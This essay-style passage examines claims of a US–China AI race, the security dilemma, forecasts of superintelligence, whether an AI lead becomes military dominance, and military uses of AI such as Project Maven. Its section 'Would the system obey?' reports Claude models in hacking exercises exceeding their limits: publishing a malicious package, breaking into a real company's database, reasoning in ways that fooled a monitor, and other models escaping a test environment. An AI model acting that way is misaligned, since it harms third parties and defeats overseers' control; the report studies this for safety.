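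The Chinese term for AGI may cause some confusion. A more literal translation would be "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that equals or surpasses people. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, much as Scharre does.

Government documents are an imperfect guide, because a state with a secret programme would not announce it. *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy, therefore also looks at how China has used its computing power. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. If Chinese leaders wanted a crash programme of their own, they would probably have to bring together chips now spread among many companies, and *Transformer* finds no concerted effort to do so.

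This is good evidence that the Chinese government is not running a Manhattan Project for AGI, but weaker evidence against a race between companies. The US government has not taken control of the country's AI chips either, yet American companies are trying to build AGI. The leaders of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, have said they want to build it too.

Chinese AI developers have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market launch, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution observes that Chinese developers compete more on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award,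 computing's highest honour, thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

Some of China's restraint may be forced. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, says that building ever larger models would make little sense for Chinese laboratories with fewer chips and less capital. They might choose differently if they had more chips, so their current strategy is poor evidence of what the Chinese government would do without these shortages.

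The performance of Chinese models is the best reason to keep the question open. In late 2026, the most capable models that anyone could download were Chinese, and they were only months behind the leading American ones. China could therefore join a race soon after deciding to. However, as the bomber gap showed, being able to race does not prove that a country intends to.

*Transformer* is arguing for a position, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also has positions and connections in the AI debate, which the article discloses. Several of the specialists it quotes know China well, but their agreement does not show what the whole field thinks. The available evidence does not establish the strongest claim, that Beijing is already running a state programme to reach AGI before the United States. There is good evidence for a weaker claim, that Chinese companies are capable competitors and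 that some of them aim at AGI.

American policy is less consistent than talk of a race suggests. Officials under President Biden tried to slow China's progress by restricting its access to chips, partly because they feared that whoever reached AGI first would dominate. President Trump's advisers have been divided. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. It is not obvious that two governments are in the same race if they disagree about what the goal is, or whether there is one.

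### The security dilemma

Scharre thinks "security dilemma", a term the political scientist Robert Jervis defined in 1978, describes the situation better than "arms race". In a security dilemma, one state's precautions can make another less safe, even without extraordinary spending or hostile intentions on either side. If the United States builds faster defences because it fears a Chinese attack, Chinese planners may see a force better able to attack them, and respond in kind.

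Making a rival less secure can deter aggression, as Charles Glaser pointed out, so it is not always a mistake. It is harmful when the rival's response leaves the first state no safer, or worse off. During the First World War, German interest in poison gas grew partly from fear of what the French were developing. Both sides then used gas, which added to soldiers' suffering without giving either side a significant advantage.

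Scharre sees two ways military AI could have similar results. The first is speed. If one side lets machines react in seconds, the other may feel forced to do the same, until neither can control how a fight escalates. Stock exchanges have had this problem with automated trading, which has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators now halt trading when prices move too fast, but no regulator can halt a battle. Scharre accepts that one could call this an "arms race in speed", in the sense that biologists speak of arms races between predators and prey.

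The other danger is rushed development. Armed forces want reliable weapons, but they also tolerate accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to combat, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Managers developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, were under time pressure and carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

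The V-22's managers put meeting a funding deadline ahead of testing, according to the programme's manager, though no foreign rival forced them to hurry. The case shows that armed forces cut corners under pressure, but not that competition with China is the pressure that matters most. Military programmes would still face many deadlines if all talk of an AI race ended.

### Can talk of a race start one?

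*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, separates the dangers of describing AI development as a race from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. The description can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes careful discussion of how to use AI seem like a luxury. It can also persuade governments and companies that others are rushing, so they rush too and cut corners on safety.

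A simple example shows when this would happen. Suppose two countries can each test a new military system thoroughly or rush it into service. If both test, neither gains or loses. If only one rushes, it gains 4 from its lead but can expect to lose 6 through accidents, for a net loss of 2, while the country that tests loses 10 because it is left behind. If both rush, neither gets a lead and each loses 6 through accidents.

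Each country would rather test if it were sure the other would test, since 0 is better than −2. But it would rather rush if it were sure the other would rush, since −6 is better than −10. Let q be the probability that the rival rushes. The expected loss is 10q from testing and 2 + 4q from rushing. Rushing is better when 10q is greater than 2 + 4q, that is, when q is greater than one third.

If officials in each country see a 20% chance that the other will rush, both countries test their systems and both are safe. If speeches and newspaper articles raise that estimate to 40%, both rush, and the higher estimate then looks correct to each of them. This happens without either government lying or acting foolishly.

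The result depends on how much the lead is worth. If it were worth 10 instead of 4, a country would gain by rushing whatever its rival did, and talk would make no difference. People who believe that AI offers an overwhelming advantage to whoever gets it first are in effect assuming a game like this. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore strongest for ordinary military systems, where an unreliable product is worth little and both sides have good reason to test.

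Shanahan described much the same process to the Senate, saying that exaggerated claims about AI and ignorance of other countries' progress were increasing mutual suspicion. Leaders in China and the United States, he said, were each convinced that the other was rapidly developing military AI. He feared that both would rush out systems that were "untested, unproven, and potentially unsafe". He was warning of a future danger, however, and did not identify a system that either country had already rushed into service for this reason.

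Some direct evidence suggests that American language affects the debate in China. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, where a Chinese participant said the opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is one person's account, and it is more about the mood of the debate than about any Chinese government decision.

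Stronger evidence is needed to show that race talk has changed Chinese policy, such as Chinese officials citing American statements when they approved a programme, or a jump in spending soon after those statements. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 still used cautious wording about AGI after years of American talk about a race to reach it. American actions, especially the restrictions on chips, have probably mattered more to Beijing than American rhetoric, although American officials used the idea of a race to justify those restrictions.

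Rivalry has not ruled out cooperation either. According to *Transformer*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2026 that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Shanahan had asked for such talks in 2023 and wanted them to include defence officials who had worked with AI themselves.

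## Would superintelligence give one country decisive military power?

People who believe in a race to AGI usually think the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If so, being a few months behind in AI could matter more than being years behind in ships or missiles. The idea depends on a chain of predictions, some much better supported than others.

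### From faster research to dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case that superintelligence would be militarily decisive in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. He expected AGI as soon as 2027. A company could then run huge numbers of AI researchers day and night, and these would build better and faster ones, so a decade of progress might take a year or less. The law and national security website Lawfare quotes his conclusion that superintelligence would give the United States or China "a decisive economic and military advantage". Aschenbrenner compares this advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had technology perhaps twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's and routed its large army while losing few soldiers.

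A small lead could grow large if AI speeds up research. Suppose two laboratories are six months apart, and AI makes research ten times faster once a laboratory reaches a certain point. In the six months before the follower gets there, the leader makes five years' worth of progress at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too, but its systems remain five years behind by that measure, or more if the leader is still accelerating. The lead is the time between the laboratories multiplied by the speed-up, so if AI only doubles the speed of research, the same six-month gap gives a lead of one year.

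*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns the argument into a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. It draws on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". The story has two alternative endings, one in which a slowdown keeps the AIs under control and one in which they kill nearly all of humanity.

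Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a lead in superintelligence would become military power by speeding up all military invention. They distinguish two results. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could subdue others without neutralising their nuclear weapons, for instance through a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a rival's infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise those weapons, leaving rivals no means of recovering. It might do this by finding every submarine and mobile launcher, or by building a missile defence that stops any retaliation.

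Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because Hernán Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies and smallpox killed many of the defenders.

Mitre (2025), *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, was more guarded. In this testimony, Jim Mitre of RAND asked US senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. He drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd, which treats AGI as plausible but its timing as deeply uncertain. The paper lists five problems: a sudden "wonder weapon", slower shifts in power between countries, non-experts able to make weapons of mass destruction, artificial agents that diverge from their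 purpose, and instability as countries rush to be first. Mitre warned that reducing one of these problems could worsen another. For example, a country that hurries to build the wonder weapon has less time to make sure it can control the weapon.

Three separate claims recur in these works: very powerful systems are coming soon, intelligence converts into military dominance, and the systems may act against their operators' intentions. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within some period, the country that owns it has a 50% chance of keeping control of it, and a controlled superintelligence has a 20% chance of giving that country military dominance. The chance that one country gains dominance this way is then 5%, and it would be only 10% even if superintelligence were certain to arrive.

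### Lindsay's case against the AGI story

Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and war at Georgia Tech, rejected nearly every step of this argument in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (November 2025). He put the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. By AGI he meant a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, which is a stricter standard than matching them. He accepted that machines would beat people at many specific tasks, as they already did at chess.

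Lindsay mainly argues that nobody can automate judgment. Military planners often divide a decision into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can observe, weapons can act, and AI can fill gaps in the data with predictions. But people still have to decide what the war is for, which risks are acceptable and what counts as success. Lindsay thinks machines cannot do this because they have no stake in the outcome, and he quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who said that "computers don't give a damn". On this view, an army that automates prediction needs more human judgment, because people must decide what to predict and how to act on the predictions.

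This is a serious objection to the idea of an AI that acts as a general, but a weaker one to the idea of an AI that designs weapons, because a country's leaders could choose the goals themselves and use the system only to invent sensors, missiles and hacking tools, as *Superintelligence Strategy* describes.

Lindsay also argues that AGI stories contradict themselves. His example is the last book by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, written with Eric Schmidt, Craig Mundie and Eleanor Runde. It predicts that AI will become both a key source of order and a destabilising force, and that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence even though machines will kill with great precision. In logic, a theory that contains a contradiction can support any conclusion.

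The quoted passages are mostly in tension rather than contradictory. Gunpowder destroyed some political orders and helped create others, and an army can have accurate missiles but poor information about where to aim them. The book's claim that humanity will either lose control of a race or fall under one victor is logically consistent because it presents the two outcomes as alternatives. A weaker version of Lindsay's complaint still holds. A forecast that allows for both total order and total chaos is very hard to prove wrong, and readers should ask what evidence would count against it.

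The remaining argument is about motives. Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029. AI companies benefit from promises of AGI, and they may also benefit from safety rules that new competitors cannot afford to follow. Defence contractors and the officials who buy from them gain from the prospect of a Chinese victory. Aschenbrenner, for example, was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, when he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. As with the missile gap, however, the fact that someone stands to gain from a forecast is a reason to check it, and in 2026 researchers could check part of this one.

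### Is superintelligence close?

The most direct new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the company's performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI's help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

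That supports the first step in Aschenbrenner's argument, but the figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. Most of the tasks had clear answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment to some extent, though they know who made it and how, unlike with the old cyber warnings from anonymous officials.

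Forecasters reacted strongly to the report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, and called this the naive extrapolation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on *AI 2027*, say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it.

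By 19 November the news had reached the military press. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) wrote in Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

The group's forecasts had already moved in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. The table combines the team's successive forecasts, including those in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

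| Date of forecast | What the team expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with median dates somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding three to five years later than in its previous model |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding by mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median, previously late 2029) |
| August 2026 | A 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo, the most bullish member) |
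| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027, and a 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that can automate all white-collar work |

People who revise their estimates both up and down look more like honest forecasters than threat inflators, but the size of the revisions shows how little anyone should rely on a particular date. Even in the team's most aggressive August model, there was less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one Lifland and colleagues inferred in November. They call METR's report the biggest influence on their new forecast, and much of the wider shift in opinion that month was also a response to it. It would be a mistake to treat several alarming forecasts that draw on one report as independent evidence. RAND strategists made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles, when all their calculations began from Air Force intelligence.

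Informed opinion also remains divided. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. He also lists many sceptics.

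AI had meanwhile solved famous open problems in mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes OpenAI's AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

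These results count against Lindsay's description of language models as machines that produce plausible text without regard to truth, because a program can check every step of a formal proof and reject one that is merely plausible. But this also makes mathematics a favourable case for the models. No program can determine whether a war is worth fighting or check an assessment of an enemy leader's resolve, so the proofs do little to weaken Lindsay's argument about judgment.

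Recent events make his estimate of approximately zero hard to defend, although they have not refuted him about 2027, because no system in 2026 meets his definition of AGI. He based the estimate less on the pace of AI research than on a philosophical view of what minds are. Suppose he is 95% sure of that view and that, if he is wrong, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2041. The overall chance is then 3%, which is small but large enough to matter when the possible harm is very great.

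### Would a lead turn into dominance?

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asks what AGI would change in war if someone built it. He concludes that its advantages would be real but easy to exaggerate. He grants that AGI may come and leaves the question of timing to others, so the proofs and forecasts of 2026 hardly affect his argument.

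He first argues that cleverness is of limited use against an opponent who is trying to be unpredictable. If a defender tosses a coin to decide which of two roads to guard, even the most intelligent attacker will guess right only half the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on luck as well as a clever deception. If French and British generals had seen through the deception sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. A superior intelligence might find the best gamble available, but it could still lose. Against a well-prepared defence, the attacker would lose lives and equipment even on the least damaging route through.

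Better sensors could change this by showing the attacker which road the defender has chosen. But opponents adapt, as in Ukraine, where each side countered the other's drones with jamming and even nets. A weapon that gives one side a great advantage also becomes the other side's first target, so an army that relied on AI would need a constant supply of replacements. Its capacity to manufacture them would limit what its AI could achieve.

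Production also limits how quickly new inventions reach the battlefield. Suppose a weapon needs four years of research, then six years of testing, manufacture and training. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the whole process takes 6.4 years instead of ten, and even instantaneous research would only reduce it to six. AI might also speed up the later stages through better factories and simulated tests, but that would have to happen before the lead became decisive.

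SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) relays a scenario in which this slowness also hurts the defender. AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, so by 2040 navies have sensors not otherwise expected until the end of the century. At that point, the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles, has not yet been deployed. A country could therefore spend decades building a weapon that faster research makes obsolete, although a rival would still have to manufacture the sensors and place them across the oceans.

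A lead in AI could turn into military power fastest through hacking, because software needs no factory. The skills of Anthropic's Mythos models are some evidence for this. Weisiger accepts that a large advantage is most plausible in cyber attack, but expects existing defences to limit it, especially "air gaps", which keep critical computers off any outside network. Air gaps are strong but not perfect. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably crossed one on a USB stick. Even so, disrupting many systems for days is much easier than disabling a whole country for as long as a war lasts.

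The length of the lead also matters. The Cipher Brief, a national security website, reports estimates that the best Chinese models trail American ones by three to seven months, and argues that this gap matters little because armed forces take far longer to adopt a new system. With AI making research 1.7 times as fast, seven months yield about a year of progress at the old pace. The leader would need to make research about 34 times as fast to turn seven months into a twenty-year gap, like the one Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War. That might be possible if each advance speeds up the next, but nobody has observed anything close to it. The follower may also narrow the gap by theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model too.

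Nuclear weapons set the most important limit on the military advantage superintelligence could give one country. Rodriguez summarises an interview in which Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, scholars at the Carnegie Endowment, argue that AI cannot give one state total dominance while its rivals can answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike. An attacker would need near-perfect results. If it had to destroy 200 launchers and had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, it would have only about a 13% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% per launcher, that chance rises to about 82%, which still leaves nearly one chance in five that a surviving launcher destroys at least one of the attacker's cities. The attacker's leaders would have to rely on calculated odds because they could not rehearse the strike against the real target.

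AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in June 2026, replies that the obstacles to a disarming strike have been expense and scale, not the laws of physics. It adds that an attacker with good missile defences could tolerate a few surviving missiles. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* says such a strike would become feasible with large numbers of surveillance satellites, missile defences in space and more accurate weapons. These technologies are known, but they are too expensive or too slow to deploy in the numbers required, and AI would have to cut the cost enormously. The warning that nuclear deterrence may not last for ever is fair, but the attacker would still need to expand its factories and launch pads, and rivals can watch that happen.

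Governments usually fight for limited aims, such as a piece of territory or a change of policy, and stop when their losses outweigh what they could gain. Lindsay describes war as a form of bargaining in which the willingness to suffer matters as well as the ability to destroy. The United States had far more military power than its opponents in Afghanistan and Iraq, but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger doubts that AI propaganda would solve this problem, since people who suspect that a message comes from an enemy's AI may resist more stubbornly.

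But a country could benefit from a lead without conquering anyone. If it could quickly win a war over one island, or switch off a neighbour's power stations, it might get concessions without fighting. Weisiger's argument also allows for a growing gap between armies that can use AI well and those that cannot, so weaker countries have more to fear than great powers. These are ordinary military advantages, which can be large without being decisive in Aschenbrenner's sense.

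If a lead began to look decisive, rivals would probably try to stop it, and Hendrycks and colleagues build their strategy around this expectation. In what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that sees a rival reaching for dominance sabotages the rival's project, perhaps by hacking to spoil the training of a model or, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. The idea is based on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. They believe something like Mutual Assured AI Malfunction already exists between AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would respond to each step, build data centres far from cities, and let others see what happens inside them.

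The strategy only works if governments can tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a breakthrough in training may look from outside like any other month of heavy computing. A government that waits for proof may act too late, while one that reasons from a rival's chip supply and presumed aims may attack a data centre over a threat that does not exist. American analysts reasoned in a similar way from the floor space of a Moscow factory. Inflated claims about superintelligence could therefore start a war even if superintelligence would never have given any country dominance.

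### Would the system obey?

A country cannot dominate others with a system it does not control. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this, arguing that a state with a powerful AI either keeps control of it and threatens its rivals or loses control and endangers everyone. Until recently the evidence about control came mostly from artificial tests, but in 2026 AI models broke into real computer systems.

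*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases involving different Claude models. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target in a hacking exercise. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised its surroundings were real, but in most reruns it continued the attack.

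Anthropic at first treated the break-ins mainly as operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. Its researchers then replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. One type of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

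Similar incidents occurred elsewhere. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate British government test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions.

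These cases undermine the sceptical view that machines exceed their instructions only in films, but they are much weaker evidence for a machine revolt. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task, worked with other copies or tried to hide what they had done. They behaved like a burglar hired to test one house who also breaks into the neighbour's because the job seems to require it. Lindsay's quotation from Haugeland fits this behaviour rather well, since a system may be dangerous precisely because it does not care about consequences.

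In a simulated rerun of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted this way only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything and safeguards would block most attempts.

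An armed force that wanted a cyberweapon would instruct the model to attack and would have to remove the safeguards that stop it from hacking, as the testers did. If the model treated a hospital or a third country's network as part of its target, the victim might reasonably conclude that the attack was deliberate. A government could not turn superior AI into dependable military power without knowing that the system would stay within its orders, and the pre-release tests had not shown Anthropic that these models might exceed their orders.

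## What do armed forces use AI for today?

Some military AI steers drones into their targets, as in Ukraine, but most of the AI that soldiers and officials use day to day searches, sorts and summarises information. Armed forces want it because they receive more information than people can examine in the time they have, a problem known as information overload. In 2026 the United States used such software to help plan attacks on thousands of targets in Iran.

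### More video than anyone could watch

Drew (2010) reported in *Military Is Deluged in Intelligence From Drones* that American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded about 24 years' worth of video in 2009, nearly three times as much as in 2007. Staff watched the footage live for immediate threats. According to Newser, officials had also hoped to study the recordings for insurgents' longer-term movements, but had analysed only a small fraction of the footage.

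A year later, Air Force staff were reviewing 1,000 hours of video, 1,000 high-altitude photographs and hundreds of hours of intercepted signals every day, according to *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011). Watching 1,000 hours of video takes 125 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. One lieutenant in Virginia monitored ten screens for 12 hours at a time while following as many as 30 written conversations and listening to the pilot of a spy plane.

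Satellites have since widened the gap. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar's images alone would take about 31,000 analysts.

Information overload may have contributed to one of the worst American attacks on civilians in Afghanistan. On 21 February 2010, in Uruzgan province, helicopters fired on three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians, killing up to 23 and injuring 12. A drone crew in Nevada had been watching the convoy while exchanging dozens of text and radio messages with analysts and troops. The crew had solid reports of children in the group but did not pay enough attention to those reports, and concluded that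 the convoy threatened American soldiers nearby. A senior officer briefed on the inquiry told Shanker and Richtel that "information overload" was an accurate description. He thought the deaths were avoidable "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately".

The official summary, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), lists inaccurate reports from the drone crew, command posts that failed to analyse the situation, and contrary information that the crew "ignored or downplayed". It does not mention overload. A study published by Article 36 (2022), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, offers another reading, in which the people involved had already settled on a strike and interpreted what they saw so that it met the rules for one.

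All three explanations may be partly right, but they call for different remedies. Better sorting might have put the reports of children in front of the commander, but it would have done much less to influence people who were looking for grounds to fire.

### From a satellite image to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into military operations. Jack Shanahan directed it, and Marine colonel Drew Cukor ran it day to day. Its first task was to label objects in drone video. After a week of trials in the Middle East, the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

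Early users of Project Maven were less impressed. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, describes its first trials in Somalia in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). The software assessed each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it. They returned to it after the team sent someone who understood their work, and the software eventually spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

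After Google withdrew in 2018, the data company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, a digital map that staff use to view information from many sources and plan attacks. All American combatant commands, the headquarters that each run operations in a region or field, now use it. The table shows what happens in the system after a satellite photographs a lorry carrying a missile launcher.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
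|---|---|---|
| Detection | Scans the image and draws a labelled box around the lorry | An analyst confirms, corrects or rejects the label |
| Merging | Puts the lorry on a map with radar signals, intercepted messages, reports and the positions of friendly forces | Analysts work out what the combined evidence means |
| Ranking | Helps to order the lorry among other possible targets | Staff decide whether it is a lawful target and how much it matters |
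| Recommendation | Lists aircraft or launchers that could hit it, compared by time, distance and fuel | An officer chooses one of them, or none |
| Approval | Sends the request up the chain of command and passes on the order | A commander approves or refuses the strike |
| Assessment | Displays new images of the site | Analysts judge the damage |

Merging data may save the most time. In 2024 Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, fed 179 sources of data into the system. Cukor recalled that before such tools, intelligence staff spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

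Detection is more prone to error. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Even much better software produces many false alarms when the object it is looking for is rare. Suppose a set of images shows 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. Software that finds 80% of the launchers and wrongly marks 2% of the other vehicles will mark 80 launchers and 198 harmless vehicles. An analyst then has to check only 278 vehicles instead of 10,000, but about seven in ten of those are false alarms, and nobody may ever look at the 20 launchers the software missed.

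A correct detection can also lead to a bad decision, because detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside it. In 2019 American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. During the raid, Maven detected a vehicle that the Americans had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. The attack killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

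People still make the final decision to attack, but they do fewer of the steps before it. Manson watched the system's developers at work in 2023 and 2024 and found that people were involved at six points in the cycle that leads to a strike. Computers were replacing them at three of these points, and at one, the person was becoming a supervisor.

### Twenty people or two thousand?

The most quoted figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The study reports that the corps's targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. Many consider the older cell the most efficient in American military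 history.

To learn how the corps had got useful software so quickly, Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and observed one development exercise. The team credited senior officers who backed the project, flexible contracts with at least 21 companies, and a 90-day cycle in which soldiers tried each version and developers improved it. For instance, when changing weather made the image recognition less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to fix it.

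The team did not set out to compare Maven with the older cell. The comparison has no footnote, and Probasco does not say whether "performance" means the number of targets, speed or accuracy. The older cell was fighting a war, while the corps was firing at practice targets. The two numbers may also count different things, since the 20 were members of the cell and the 2,000 seem to include people who supported it. The 20 also leave out the companies and agencies that trained Maven's software.

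The old process involved so much copying that a large saving in labour is still plausible, but nobody has shown that the saving is a hundredfold. Tech Brew applied the figures to the 2026 war, writing that AI "apparently" helped cut the work of 2,000 analysts to about 20 people in Iran. The figures come from a study finished in 2024, so they cannot be evidence of what happened in that war. Repeating a number without its context can inflate claims about a technology's benefits as well as its dangers.

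Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, was more reserved and gave the system a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. Army leaders hoped that Maven would eventually let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If twenty people shared that work, each would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 if two people had to agree on each one.

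### A language model in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The Americans struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. Stanley confirmed in May that American forces had used the Maven Smart System for these missions, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*.

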